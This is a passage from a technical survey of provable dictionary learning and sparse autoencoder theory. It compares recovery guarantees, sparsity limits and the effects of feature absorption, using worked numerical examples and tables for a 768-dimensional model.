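Once a cluster is complete, its atom is easy to find. We can use inner products to pick out the activations that contain the atom with the same sign, then average them so that the other atoms cancel. Alternatively, we can take the direction of greatest variance within the cluster. This estimate has a small error that more data can't remove, but it doesn't rely on the other atoms averaging to zero.

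The theorem allows $k$ up to about $\sqrt d/\log d$ or $m^{2/5}$, whichever is smaller. The second limit is about 28 for $m = 4096$, and testing larger groups of activations raises it close to $\sqrt m$. The basic version needs on the order of $(m^2/k^2 + mk^2)\log m$ activations for a rough estimate, plus a few more for each additional digit of accuracy. For $m = 4096$ and $k = 28$ this is about 27 million, ignoring constants, and an SAE trains on far more tokens than that.

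Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli independently developed a similar method in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013). A second paper, *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (2013), starts with a good estimate of the dictionary and improves it. Arora and colleagues report that these results require $k$ to be at most of order $d^{1/4}$ or $d^{1/6}$, which is about 5 or 3 for $d = 768$. They also report that the clustering method assumes independent strengths of $\pm1$.

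### Where the square-root limit comes from

When two activations have no atom in common, their inner product is a sum of $k^2$ terms, one for each pair of atoms. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt d$. If the signs of the terms are random, the sum has a typical size of

$$\sqrt{k^2\cdot\tfrac1d} = \frac{k}{\sqrt d}$$

For $d = 768$, the interference is about 0.36 when $k = 10$, about 1 when $k = 28$ and 1.44 when $k = 40$, while a shared atom contributes only 1. At the sparsity of Nelson and colleagues' SAE, a single inner product is therefore an unreliable test of whether two activations share an atom. If the signs were not random, all $k^2$ terms could have the same sign, and the limit on $k$ would drop to order $d^{1/4}$.

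Coherence guarantees for a known dictionary also hold only up to sparsity of order $\sqrt d$, and for some years this seemed to be a natural limit for dictionary learning.

Comparing 28 with 40 gives only a rough sense of scale, because it ignores constants and logarithms, which matter at $d = 768$. The bound of Arora and colleagues also falls as coherence rises. For 4,096 random atoms, with a coherence of about 0.19, it allows less than one active feature if we set its unstated constant to one. The theorem then wouldn't guarantee that the algorithm works on such data, though it still might.

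### Alternating updates from a good start

In practice, people usually learn dictionaries by alternating between two steps. They estimate the codes using the current dictionary, then improve the dictionary using those codes. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, note that these simple methods far outperform the earlier algorithms with guarantees in speed, data requirements and quality of solution. They set out to explain why, by analysing the following version:

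$$\hat z = \mathrm{threshold}(\hat A^\top x),\qquad \hat A \leftarrow \hat A + \eta\,\mathrm{average}\big[(x-\hat A\hat z)\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat z)^\top\big]$$

The first step multiplies the input once by the transposed dictionary and sets small values to zero. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does much the same, but with separate weights. The second step moves the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error, with step size $\eta$. The analysis is therefore an early guarantee for a procedure close to training an SAE.

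O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-step encoder can't recover every feature's strength exactly when the dictionary is overcomplete. But the proof by Arora and colleagues only requires the encoder to identify the active atoms and their signs. The encoder does this with very high probability if the estimated atoms are close enough to the true ones, $k$ is at most of order $\sqrt d/\log d$, and no active feature is too weak.

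On each input where feature $i$ is active, the reconstruction error includes the difference between the true atom $a_i$ and its estimate, along with errors from the other active atoms. When we correct for the sign of $z_i$ and average over these inputs, the other errors mostly cancel and the difference remains. Each update therefore shrinks the estimate's error by a constant factor, until the error is of order $\sqrt{k/d}$. Arora and colleagues also give a modified update that removes nearly all of this remaining error by taking out the other atoms' components along $a_i$'s current estimate before encoding.

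Each update needs on the order of $mk$ fresh activations, up to logarithmic factors. Finding a starting point is harder, because every estimated atom must already be within about $1/\log d$ of a true one. If the constant in this bound is one, then for $d = 768$ the distance can be at most about 0.15, which corresponds to a cosine of at least about 0.99. Among 4,096 random directions, the closest to a true atom would have a cosine of only about 0.14 with it. Arora and colleagues therefore give a separate algorithm that finds a suitable start by reweighting activations in pairs. It works even if $m$ is unknown.

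Other theorems show that the true dictionary is a local minimum of a training objective. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, proved this for the sum of absolute strengths when $m = d$, as described earlier. Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, extended the result to overcomplete dictionaries, noisy activations and some outliers, showing that a local minimum then lies near the true dictionary. An earlier analysis, *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning* (2012), requires the coherence to be at most of order $1/k$. If the constant is one, this limit is 0.025 for $k = 40$, which is below the Welch bound of 0.033 for the running example.

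A local minimum near the true dictionary is useful only if training reaches it. Razaviyayn and colleagues designed algorithms that provably converge to stationary points, where no small change gives a first-order improvement. But an objective can have many stationary points, and neither these convergence results nor the proofs that a local minimum exists near the true dictionary guarantee that training will reach that minimum. *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning* describes going from local to global guarantees as a remaining challenge.

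### Denser codes

Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, got past $\sqrt d$ for overcomplete dictionaries by using high moments. For a direction $u$ of length one, they compute the average of $(x^\top u)^r$ over the activations, for some large even $r$. With suitably scaled codes, this is close to

$$\sum_{i=1}^m (a_i^\top u)^r$$

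Raising the inner products to a high power makes the largest ones dominate the sum, so the directions that maximise it lie close to atoms. The method resembles the search for high kurtosis in ICA, which uses fourth powers. But when features aren't fully independent, the average differs from this sum, and more data doesn't shrink the difference. This can create false local maxima, which make an ordinary step-by-step search unreliable.

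Sum-of-squares relaxation avoids that search. It solves a convex problem whose solution is a table of numbers that behave like the low-order moments of a probability distribution over the best directions. A real distribution of this kind would be concentrated near the atoms and their opposites. The algorithm randomly reweights this hypothetical distribution, which sometimes gives one atom much more weight than the rest, and then recovers that atom as the leading eigenvector of a matrix of second moments. Barak and colleagues prove that this works even if the numbers don't come from a real distribution, because every inequality in their argument follows from squares being nonnegative.

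The algorithm doesn't require low coherence. It runs in polynomial time when the fraction of active features is at most $d^{-\delta}$ for some fixed $\delta > 0$, and in quasipolynomial time, growing like $d^{\log d}$, when the fraction is a small constant. These running times are for a fixed accuracy and rise steeply as the required accuracy increases. Arora and colleagues point out that an error of $1/k$ per atom, which many applications need, would take exponential time. *More Algorithms for Provable Dictionary Learning* (2014) also handles nearly constant fractions in quasipolynomial time, but Barak and colleagues note that it makes fairly strong assumptions about the dictionary, including that the atoms are partly sparse.

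Novikov and White use pairwise inner products again but average over many of them. In the running example, the squared inner product of two activations has a mean of about 2.1 if they share no atom and 3.1 if they share one, when the strengths are $\pm1$. This is too small a difference to classify one pair, but it shows up over a large sample. Their algorithm, SPORADIC, works as follows:

1. Pick an activation $x_j$ and compute the covariance of all the activations, weighting each $x_i$ by $(x_j^\top x_i)^2$. Activations that share atoms with $x_j$ get more weight on average, so the result has extra variance along those atoms.
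2. Subtract the part that matches the ordinary covariance. The $k$ leading eigenvectors of what remains approximately span the subspace of the atoms in $x_j$.
3. Repeat this for other activations and intersect the subspaces. When an intersection is a single line, it gives an estimate of an atom.
4. Use the estimated atoms to work out which activations contain each one, re-estimate the atoms from those activations, and finally average the activations after correcting their signs.

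Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness proof also intersected subspaces, but it needed many activations with exactly the same support to identify each subspace. SPORADIC can estimate a subspace from activations whose supports only partly overlap. For $m = 4096$ and $k = 40$, intersecting the subspaces in pairs would be enough, since two random supports share only 0.39 atoms on average.

The theorem allows $k$ to grow almost in proportion to $d$, but only in very high dimensions. Its limit on $k$ is slightly below $d/(\log d)^6$. With all constants set to one, this is about 0.009 for $d = 768$ and doesn't exceed $\sqrt d$ until $d$ is around $10^{20}$. The theorem also requires more than about $d(\log d)^2$ atoms, or 34,000 for $d = 768$. It shows that $\sqrt d$ isn't a fundamental barrier to polynomial-time recovery, but its guarantee doesn't cover language models of ordinary size.

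The table compares the algorithms, where $p$ is the number of activations. It leaves out constants, and also logarithms except in Novikov and White's limit on $k$.

| Algorithm | Dictionary | Largest $k$ | Codes assumed | Activations | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | Square | $\sqrt d$ | Independent features, symmetric strengths | $d^2$ | Polynomial |
| Sun and colleagues | Square | Fraction of $d$ | Independent features, Gaussian strengths | $d^8$ | Polynomial |
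| Arora and colleagues, clustering | Overcomplete, low coherence | Smaller of $\sqrt d$ and $m^{2/5}$ | Triples co-occur at most a constant factor above chance, random signs | $m^2/k^2 + mk^2$ | $p^2d$ |
| Arora and colleagues, weaker assumptions | Overcomplete, low coherence | $d^{1/4}$ | Some excess co-occurrence, any signs | $m^2/k^2 + md^{3/2}/k^2$ | $p^2d + m^2p$ |
| *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* | Overcomplete, low coherence | $d^{1/4}$ or $d^{1/6}$ | Independent strengths of $\pm1$ | At least $m^2$ | Polynomial |
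| Arora and colleagues, alternating updates | Overcomplete with $m$ of order $d$, low coherence | $\sqrt d$ | Pairs co-occur at roughly chance rates, random signs | $mk$ per update | $mdp$ per update, after a start costing $md^2p$ |
| Barak and colleagues | Overcomplete with $m$ of order $d$ | $d^{1-\delta}$, or a small fraction of $d$ | Limited co-occurrence, random signs | Polynomial, or quasipolynomial at a constant fraction | The same, for fixed accuracy |
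| Novikov and White | Overcomplete, restricted isometry | $d/(\log d)^6$ | Uniformly random supports, symmetric strengths | Up to $d^4$ | $p^2d^2$ |

### The assumption of random supports

All these algorithms rely on limits to how much features depend on one another. The two for square dictionaries assume that features switch on independently, and Novikov and White assume that all supports of size $k$ are equally likely. The analysis of alternating updates requires every pair of features to co-occur at a rate within a constant factor of chance. In the running example, each feature is active on about 1% of inputs, so a pair should be active together on about one input in 10,000. The condition as stated also excludes features that never appear together, but the central step of the proof uses only the upper limit.

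Arora, Ge and Moitra's weaker assumptions let pairs of features co-occur more often than chance, but if some pairs co-occur $R$ times as often as chance, the largest $k$ falls to about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt R$. Suppose a tennis feature is active on 1% of inputs and on every input where a Wimbledon feature is active. Then $R = 100$, and for $d = 768$ the largest $k$ is about 0.5, which is less than one active feature.

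Barak and colleagues allow features to appear together more often. For equally common on-off features, their condition is roughly that when one is active, any other is active with probability at most $\tau$, where $\tau$ is also the allowed fraction of active features. They need some condition of this kind because two features that are always active together with independent Gaussian strengths have the same rotational ambiguity as Gaussian features in ICA.

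Most of the proofs also need random signs, so that unwanted terms cancel on average, whereas an SAE's codes are never negative. Both Barak and colleagues and Novikov and White suggest subtracting one activation from another. The difference $x - x'$ has code $z - z'$, in which each feature is equally likely to be positive or negative, and at most twice as many features are active. This deals with the signs if features are independent, but it doesn't if they are correlated, because

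$$\mathbb E\big[(z_i-z_i')(z_j-z_j')\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j)$$

When the Wimbledon feature is positive in the difference, the tennis feature usually is too, so their contributions don't cancel. For non-negative features, the assumption about signs therefore depends on the assumption about supports.

In late 2025, there were still only a few methods that guaranteed exact recovery, and only under highly restrictive assumptions about the dictionary and codes (*Imaging with super-resolution in changing random media*, 2025). *Iterative Atom Refinement* (2026) adds another correlation-based algorithm with a proof of full recovery, which builds on a proof that the algorithm converges to a single atom.

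Peng and colleagues relax the assumptions about codes much further. Their recovery theorems don't require features to switch on independently. They also allow non-negative strengths whose distribution differs between supports, as long as its density stays within fixed bounds. The proof shows that if a learned dictionary accurately reconstructs the activations from a true support, one of its own supports must span nearly the same subspace. Intersecting these subspaces then gives the individual atoms. But the theorems assume a dictionary that already reconstructs accurately with sparse codes. Finding such a dictionary is the computational problem, and the algorithms in the table need random supports to solve it.

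## What has been proved about sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers rarely use the algorithms in that table. They instead train SAEs by gradient descent, which those guarantees don't cover. Besides the one-step encoder and non-negative codes, SAEs differ from classical dictionary learning in how their width and sparsity are set. The researcher chooses both in advance, whereas most classical theorems assume that $m$ and $k$ match the true dictionary.

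### What the training loss rewards

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* analyses a very simple SAE, with a ReLU encoder, no offsets and no sparsity penalty. The same matrix $W$ serves as the encoder and, transposed, as the decoder, so training minimises

$$\mathbb E\,\|x-W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)\|^2$$

Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and positive otherwise, independently of the rest. Suppose the atoms form regular groups, such as two opposite directions or three directions 120 degrees apart, and the SAE has at least $m$ latents. Then, by one theorem, $W = A^\top$ minimises the loss, up to the order of the latents and some unused ones. The codes are then $\mathrm{ReLU}(A^\top Az)$, which can be wrong even though the SAE is optimal.

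For example, take the atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ with strengths 0.5, 1 and 0.8. The activation is $(0.5, 0.2)$, and the SAE returns the strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature has dropped from 1 to 0.2, below the weakest at 0.5, and the third feature is missing. No encoder could do better, because the two opposite features have partly cancelled in the activation.

For the earlier triangle of atoms with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The sparsest code for this activation is 0.4, 0.2 and 0, but the one-step encoder again misses the second feature because of interference.

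The theorem is correct for opposite pairs but not for the triangle. If $W = A^\top$, the SAE rebuilds $a_1 + a_2$ at half its length. Four latents along $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ rebuild every point in the plane exactly, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = t$. The proof shows only that the average error is zero, which doesn't guarantee that the average squared error is as small as possible.

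The same construction works in $d$ dimensions with $2d$ latents, which is 1,536 for Pythia-160M. An SAE with 4,096 latents could therefore reach zero error by copying the coordinates, whatever the true features are. About 768 latents would be active on each input, so only a limit or penalty on activity rules this solution out.

The paper's positive result lets $S$ approach 1, so that inputs with two active features contribute almost nothing to the loss. When only feature $i$ is active, at strength 1, an encoder with $W = A^\top$ computes $A^\top a_i$, whose $i$th entry is 1. If no two atoms have a positive inner product, the other entries are zero or negative, and ReLU removes them. So $W = A^\top$ is optimal in the limit and recovers every feature.

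At most $2d$ directions can satisfy the condition on inner products, so it excludes any dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ would avoid this limit, since every atom of length one has its largest inner product with itself.

The paper also claims that this solution is unique up to order when the SAE has exactly $m$ latents, but this is false as stated. The atoms $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ meet all the conditions, but rotating the four latents by 45 degrees also gives zero loss. The rotated SAE uses two latents for each feature, each at strength 0.71, and the loss doesn't depend on how many latents are active. A penalty on the sum of strengths would favour the true atoms, because the sum for each feature would be 1 instead of 1.41. The proof covers only the case of two perpendicular atoms and two latents, but the paper asserts the result for every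 dictionary.

The paper's experiments used 20-dimensional activations and SAEs with 200 latents. As the true features became sparser, fewer of them activated each latent on average, as the positive result would suggest. The paper also proposes giving the coordinates of $x$ different weights in the loss, because minimising the error in $x$ is not the same as minimising the error in $z$:

$$\|A(z-\hat z)\|^2-\|z-\hat z\|^2=(z-\hat z)^\top(A^\top A-I)(z-\hat z)$$

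On Pythia-160M, reweighting raised the average score for how well descriptions predict latents by 3.8 percentage points. The latents became easier to describe, but this is only indirect evidence that they are the true features.

### Perfect reconstruction and bad minima

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, let the encoder and decoder have separate weights. Their framework also covers transcoders, which predict a network component's output from its input, and crosscoders, which read several layers at once. They don't assume that features are independent, only that each is zero with probability at least $S$. For an SAE, they approximate the loss by considering inputs with a single active feature:

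$$\tilde L=\sum_{i=1}^m M_i\,\|a_i-\hat A\,\sigma(Wa_i)\|^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is ReLU, TopK or a similar function that either keeps a value or sets it to zero. $M_i$ is the probability that feature $i$ is the only active feature, times its mean squared strength.

The approximation is off by at most $m^2(1-S)^2C$, where $C$ is the largest squared error on any input. The bound assumes that the average number of active features per input, $m(1-S)$, is at most 1. When the average is 1, the bound equals $C$, which is uninformative. With an average of 0.1 it falls to 1% of $C$, but with 40 it would be 1,600 times $C$.

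The approximate loss is zero exactly when the SAE rebuilds every atom separately, which it can do without recovering any of them. Tang and colleagues trained an SAE on synthetic data with four known directions and got almost zero loss with latents that matched none of them. The rotated square above fails in the same way. This couldn't happen if the SAE used only one latent per input, because a single latent can rebuild an atom only if its decoder direction lies along that atom. The SAE can fail this way when it is allowed more active latents than there are active features, as happens when a researcher sets $k$ too high.

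Tang and colleagues also show that the true dictionary has a loss of at most $m^2M^2\sum_i M_i$, where $M$ is the largest inner product between two atoms. For 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the bound is about 600,000 times the loss of an SAE that always outputs zero. It is therefore useful only when the atoms are almost perpendicular.

Training can also get stuck at a solution that reconstructs poorly. As long as the set of atoms each latent responds to doesn't change, the approximate loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is fixed, but not in both together. Training can therefore stop where changing either one alone doesn't help.

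Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular atoms and two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. One latent responds to both atoms and reconstructs each as $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, while the other is dead, meaning it never fires. The total squared error is 1, the lowest that a single latent can achieve here. Using both latents could bring the loss to zero, but the dead latent receives no gradient, so training doesn't revive it. This helps explain why practitioners restart dead latents during training. Tang and colleagues also use minima of this kind to explain absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one.

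Their remedy, feature anchoring, constrains some learned features to known directions. They report much better recovery on synthetic data and real activations. However, the anchors add information from outside the activations, so if two anchored SAEs learn similar features, this may be partly because they were given the same anchors.

### Controlling how often latents fire

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* proves that a particular training method recovers the features. It assumes that the data follow $x = Az$ with non-negative codes and at most $k$ active features, and it allows $m$ to exceed $d$. It defines identifiability in terms of the smallest set of features that accounts for the data, so nobody needs to know $m$ in advance.

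The SAE uses the same direction $w_j$ to read and write latent $j$. On centred data, the latent computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j^\top x + b_j)$. The algorithm, bias adaptation, adjusts the offset $b_j$ during training so that the latent fires rarely without stopping entirely. For example, if $w_j^\top x$ had a standard Gaussian distribution, an offset of $-2.33$ would make the latent fire on about 1% of inputs. TopK instead fixes how many latents fire on each input, regardless of how often each one fires.

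The proof begins with a very wide SAE, which provides a good starting point. It then shows that the values entering the latents are approximately Gaussian, and tracks how closely a latent aligns with a feature from one update to the next until it converges. Arora and colleagues' analysis of alternating updates also required a good starting point, but used a separate algorithm to find one.

The guarantee covers a simplified version of the method, applied to data that follow the assumed model. The paper tests a more elaborate variant, Group Bias Adaptation, on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. It matched the best available trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, and its features were more consistent across random seeds than TopK's.

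### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Song and colleagues judged TopK SAEs to be stable by comparing their dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs can have identical dictionaries and still assign different codes to the same input, so comparing dictionaries isn't enough to show that SAEs are stable.

They construct a dictionary whose atoms all lie in one $k$-dimensional subspace. With $k = 2$, it could include atoms in the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,1)$. Then

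$$(1,1)=1\,(1,0)+1\,(0,1)=\tfrac23\,(1,\tfrac12)+\tfrac23\,(\tfrac12,1)$$

These two codes share no atoms but are equally sparse and equally accurate. For any continuous encoder that uses this dictionary with at most $k$ active atoms, there is another with the same guaranteed accuracy. The supports of the two encoders differ on some inputs, unless the reconstructions never use the plane that contains the interchangeable atoms.

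The theorem applies at $k = 40$ but proves only that such dictionaries exist. An SAE whose 4,096 atoms all lay in 40 of Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions would reconstruct poorly unless the activations also lay close to those 40 dimensions. The practical lesson is to measure agreement between codes as well as between atoms.

### When two accurate SAEs must agree

Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs of the same size nearly agree on both atoms and codes if they meet certain conditions. The main ones are:

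- **Approximate isometry.** For every union of two supports that actually occur, the dictionary preserves the squared length of codes to within a factor of $1 \pm \delta$, with $\delta < 1$.
- **Rich supports.** For each atom, some two observed supports have that atom and no other in common.
- **Diverse strengths.** The codes with a given support fill some region of $k$-dimensional space, so they don't all lie on a thinner set.
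- **Small error.** The reconstruction error on every input is at most some small $\varepsilon$.

The isometry condition is weaker than the usual one, which covers every possible support. After reordering the atoms and choosing signs $s_i$, the theorem gives

$$\|a_i-s_ia_i'\|\le 2\Big(1+\frac2\alpha\Big)\frac{2\sqrt k}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{1-\Big(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\Big)^2}$$

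The number $\zeta$ measures how far some $k$ codes with the same support are from being linearly dependent. A similar bound holds for the codes, and both bounds approach zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

The proof intersects subspaces, like those by Hillar and Sommer and by Peng and colleagues. Its new step is to find $k$ sufficiently different inputs that share a support in each SAE, which forces the two supports' subspaces to nearly coincide. Matching the atoms where these subspaces intersect also aligns the codes.

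This argument doesn't depend on how an encoder computed the codes, so we could replace one of the two SAEs with the true dictionary and codes. If these met the same conditions, the theorem would guarantee approximate recovery. But we can't check the conditions for features we don't know.

After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in the proof checker Lean and found that their original diversity assumption was too weak. It guaranteed $k$ diverse inputs with the same support in one SAE, but those inputs might have different supports in the other. The assumption listed above is the corrected one. Lean now verifies the atom matching and the error bounds, but that the assumption guarantees suitable inputs is proved in a separate written argument.

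The error condition is the hardest to meet. The theorem requires

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\zeta(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt k\,(\alpha+2)}$$

For activations of length one and $k = 40$, the right-hand side is at most about 0.0066, even with perfect isometry and the most diverse codes possible. Nelson and colleagues' best mean squared error on Pythia-160M was 0.148, a typical error of 0.38, which is nearly 60 times that limit. The value of $\zeta$ that their proof guarantees is also far from the best case. With 4,096 atoms it is below $10^{-3900}$, because the proof allows the second SAE to spread the inputs from one support over all $10^{96}$ of its own supports.

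We also don't know whether trained SAEs satisfy the isometry condition. Nelson and colleagues measured the average squared deviation from perfect isometry on sets of 80 atoms. It was 0.183 for a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M and 0.114 after they added a penalty, compared with about 0.103 for random directions. These averages are low, but $\delta$ depends on the worst deviation in any observed set, which could be much larger.

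### Agreement in practice

Nelson and colleagues tested agreement between codes by training each kind of SAE several times with different random seeds. They matched the atoms of two runs and divided the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. The table gives this overlap between supports and the average cosine between matched atoms. The synthetic data had random atoms, and each row adds a change to the row above.

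| SAE | Synthetic, supports | Pythia-160M, supports | Pythia-160M, atoms | Pythia-160M, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| Positive and negative codes | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| Isometry penalty | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data, two TopK runs scored 0.113, meaning they shared roughly 8 of their 40 active latents. Allowing both signs raised the number shared to about 26. Most of the remaining disagreement came from the one-step encoder, since orthogonal matching pursuit with the same dictionaries scored 0.914. The five-step encoder brought agreement close to perfect. The squared error of 0.001 was still too large for the theorem to apply, so runs can agree well outside its conditions. When the true atoms came in clusters, the final score was lower, at 0.873.

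The results were different for Pythia-160M. Allowing both signs still helped, and two runs then shared about 31 of 40 active latents, but the five-step encoder reduced this to about 22, slightly fewer than for TopK. Orthogonal matching pursuit also lowered agreement for every SAE. The results for the vision model DINOv2 were similar, with a best score of 0.585 and only 0.356 for the five-step encoder.

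Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement mainly to optimisation, meaning that training doesn't reach the best solution. Many dictionaries may also fit real activations about equally well, so that a more flexible encoder gives each run more ways to differ. These experiments can't distinguish the two explanations. Greater agreement made little difference to the SAEs' usefulness for detecting known concepts, since all four scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on a standard test.

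### A theorem for thresholded SAEs

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, state a theorem for SAEs that keep a value only if it lies above a positive threshold or below a negative one. It concerns the matrix

$$G=A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}A$$

whose off-diagonal entries measure interference between atoms. If these are small enough compared with the weakest active strength, the theorem says that an SAE with decoder $A$ and encoder $A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}$ reconstructs every activation exactly.

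This result is weaker than identifiability because the theorem sets the SAE's weights using the true atoms. It doesn't show that other dictionaries fail or that training would find this one.

The proof also assumes that every diagonal entry of $G$ is 1. But $G$ is a projection of rank $d$, so its diagonal entries add up to $d$ and average $d/m$, which is 0.19 for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions. They can all be 1 only if $m = d$. Rescaling the latents would fix the diagonal, but the proof would still show only that the SAE finds the right support and signs. The strengths it keeps would include interference, so the reconstruction would generally not be exact. Thresholds also don't overcome the limit on one-step encoders that O'Neill and colleagues proved, although Hu and colleagues suggest they do. A threshold leaves the values it keeps unchanged, so the same rank argument applies.

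With rescaled latents, the result about supports and signs is useful, but it requires coherence below $1/(2k-1)$ even if all $k$ active features are equally strong. This is the classical coherence condition, which allows at most 15 active features for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions.

Hu and colleagues' experiments use a "stability" score based on the same condition. It measures how large a share of atom pairs and inputs can satisfy the condition together, not agreement between runs. Their thresholded SAEs scored above 98% in all eight settings, while a TopK SAE with $k = 50$ scored 39% on Gemma 2 2B. With $k = 50$, a pair of atoms passes if its cosine is below $1/99$. About 37% of random pairs in that model's 2,304 dimensions would pass, so the TopK score is close to what random atoms would get. Reducing $k$ to 20 raised the score to 85%, so it depends heavily on how few latents are active.

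A high score also doesn't establish uniqueness, which requires every pair to pass. The thresholded SAE for Gemma 2 2B had about 221,000 atoms and scored 99.78% on Wikipedia text, so about 54 million pairs could fail. Hu and colleagues trained it on only 300,000 activations per layer. An SAE with nearly as many atoms as training activations can reconstruct well by memorising individual activations.

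### Which results apply at practical sparsity

Researchers commonly allow between 20 and 50 active latents. The table considers an SAE with $k = 40$ and 4,096 latents on 768-dimensional activations.

| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, recovery | Rarely more than one active feature, no positive inner products between atoms | Some optimal SAE recovers the features | No |
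| Tang and colleagues, loss approximation | At most one active feature on average | Zero approximate loss doesn't imply recovery | No, though the warning about setting $k$ too high still matters |
| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | Data from a sparse, non-negative model, trained with bias adaptation | Training recovers all the features | Not to a standard TopK SAE |
| Nelson and colleagues, unstable codes | A specially constructed dictionary | Identical dictionaries can give different codes | Yes, as a possibility |
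| Nelson and colleagues, near-agreement | Approximate isometry, rich supports, diverse strengths, very small error | Two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes | No, the error is too large |
| Hu and colleagues, after rescaling | Coherence below $1/(2k-1)$, similar strengths | An SAE given the true atoms finds supports and signs | No, at most $k = 15$ |

The near-agreement theorem is the only uniqueness result here that allows 40 active features, but raising $k$ is unlikely to make an SAE meet its conditions. More active latents reduce the reconstruction error, but the largest error the theorem allows also falls, in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$. At $k = 160$ that limit would be at most 0.0033, and the isometry condition would have to hold for sets of up to 320 atoms instead of 80.

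## Correlated and nested features

Every labrador is a dog, so a feature for labradors is active only when a feature for dogs is. Language has many such nested pairs, as well as looser correlations like the one between Wimbledon and tennis. Because of these relationships, several dictionaries sometimes fit the activations exactly, and no method can tell from the data which one is true. In other cases, the training objective gives a wrong dictionary a better score than the true one.

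### Several exact answers

Let $a_p$ be the atom for the parent feature (dog) and $a_c$ the atom for the child (labrador). For any number $\lambda$,

$$z_pa_p+z_ca_c=(z_p+\lambda z_c)\,a_p+z_c\,(a_c-\lambda a_p)$$

By the same algebra as in the tree and sidewalk example, the data can't determine the child's direction. But if $\lambda$ is positive, the same features are present under both dictionaries, which differ only in the labrador's direction and the dog's strength. The labrador's strength doesn't change, and because labradors never appear without dogs, the new dog strength is positive exactly when the old one was.

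That disagreement can be large. If the atoms are perpendicular unit vectors, $\lambda = 1$ moves the labrador atom 45 degrees from the true one.

Peng and colleagues prove a recovery theorem for nested features that allows for this ambiguity. They consider families of one parent and two children, with exactly one child active whenever the parent is. If the dictionary is large enough, has the right sparsity and reconstructs nearly as well as possible, it contains latents that fire on almost the same inputs as the parent and each child, at least for the more common families. The theorem doesn't guarantee the latents' directions. Matching when the features fire may be enough to detect labradors, but not to steer the model, because pushing an activation along $a_c - a_p$ would add "labrador" and remove "dog".

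$\lambda$ can also be negative, provided that $z_p + \lambda z_c$ never drops below zero. Peng and colleagues exclude this case by allowing children to be stronger than their parents. But if both features always have strength 1 when active, $\lambda = -1$ satisfies the condition, and the dog strength on a labrador input is $1 - 1 = 0$. In this case, known as absorption, the dog latent is inactive on labradors and the labrador atom becomes $a_c + a_p$.

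### Why training prefers absorption

Suppose the atoms are perpendicular, "dog" is active alone on 20% of inputs and together with "labrador" on 10%, and neither is active on the rest. The original SAE penalty charges for the sum of strengths. If we rescale every atom to length one, the expected sum is

$$C(\lambda)=0.2+0.1\left[(1+\lambda)+\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}\right]$$

The true dictionary, with $\lambda = 0$, has a penalty of 0.40. The penalty falls steadily as $\lambda$ decreases, reaching about 0.34 at $\lambda = -1$. All these dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, so only the penalty distinguishes them. In this example, minimizing the penalty removes the ambiguity but selects a wrong dictionary, the one with full absorption.

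A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption still helps it. Each labrador input needs one active latent instead of two, which frees one of the k active latents for another feature.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and proved that it lowers the penalty for any nested pair of this kind. Their proof allows the absorbed atom to have length greater than one, which reduces the penalty in the example to 0.30. A one-step encoder can easily produce the absorbed codes. The dog latent's encoder direction is along $a_p - a_c$, so the latent does not activate on a labrador, but its decoder direction is still along $a_p$. This mismatch between encoder and decoder may be a warning sign of absorption.

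They also trained small SAEs on four perpendicular features. The SAEs recovered all four when the features were independent. But when one feature (the child) appeared only alongside another (the parent), the child's latent absorbed the parent's direction, and the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present. A weaker form of absorption remained even when the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time. When the parent's strength varied a little, its latent sometimes fired weakly alongside the child's (at 0.22 instead of 1 in one case) and sometimes didn't fire at all.

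### Absorption in language models

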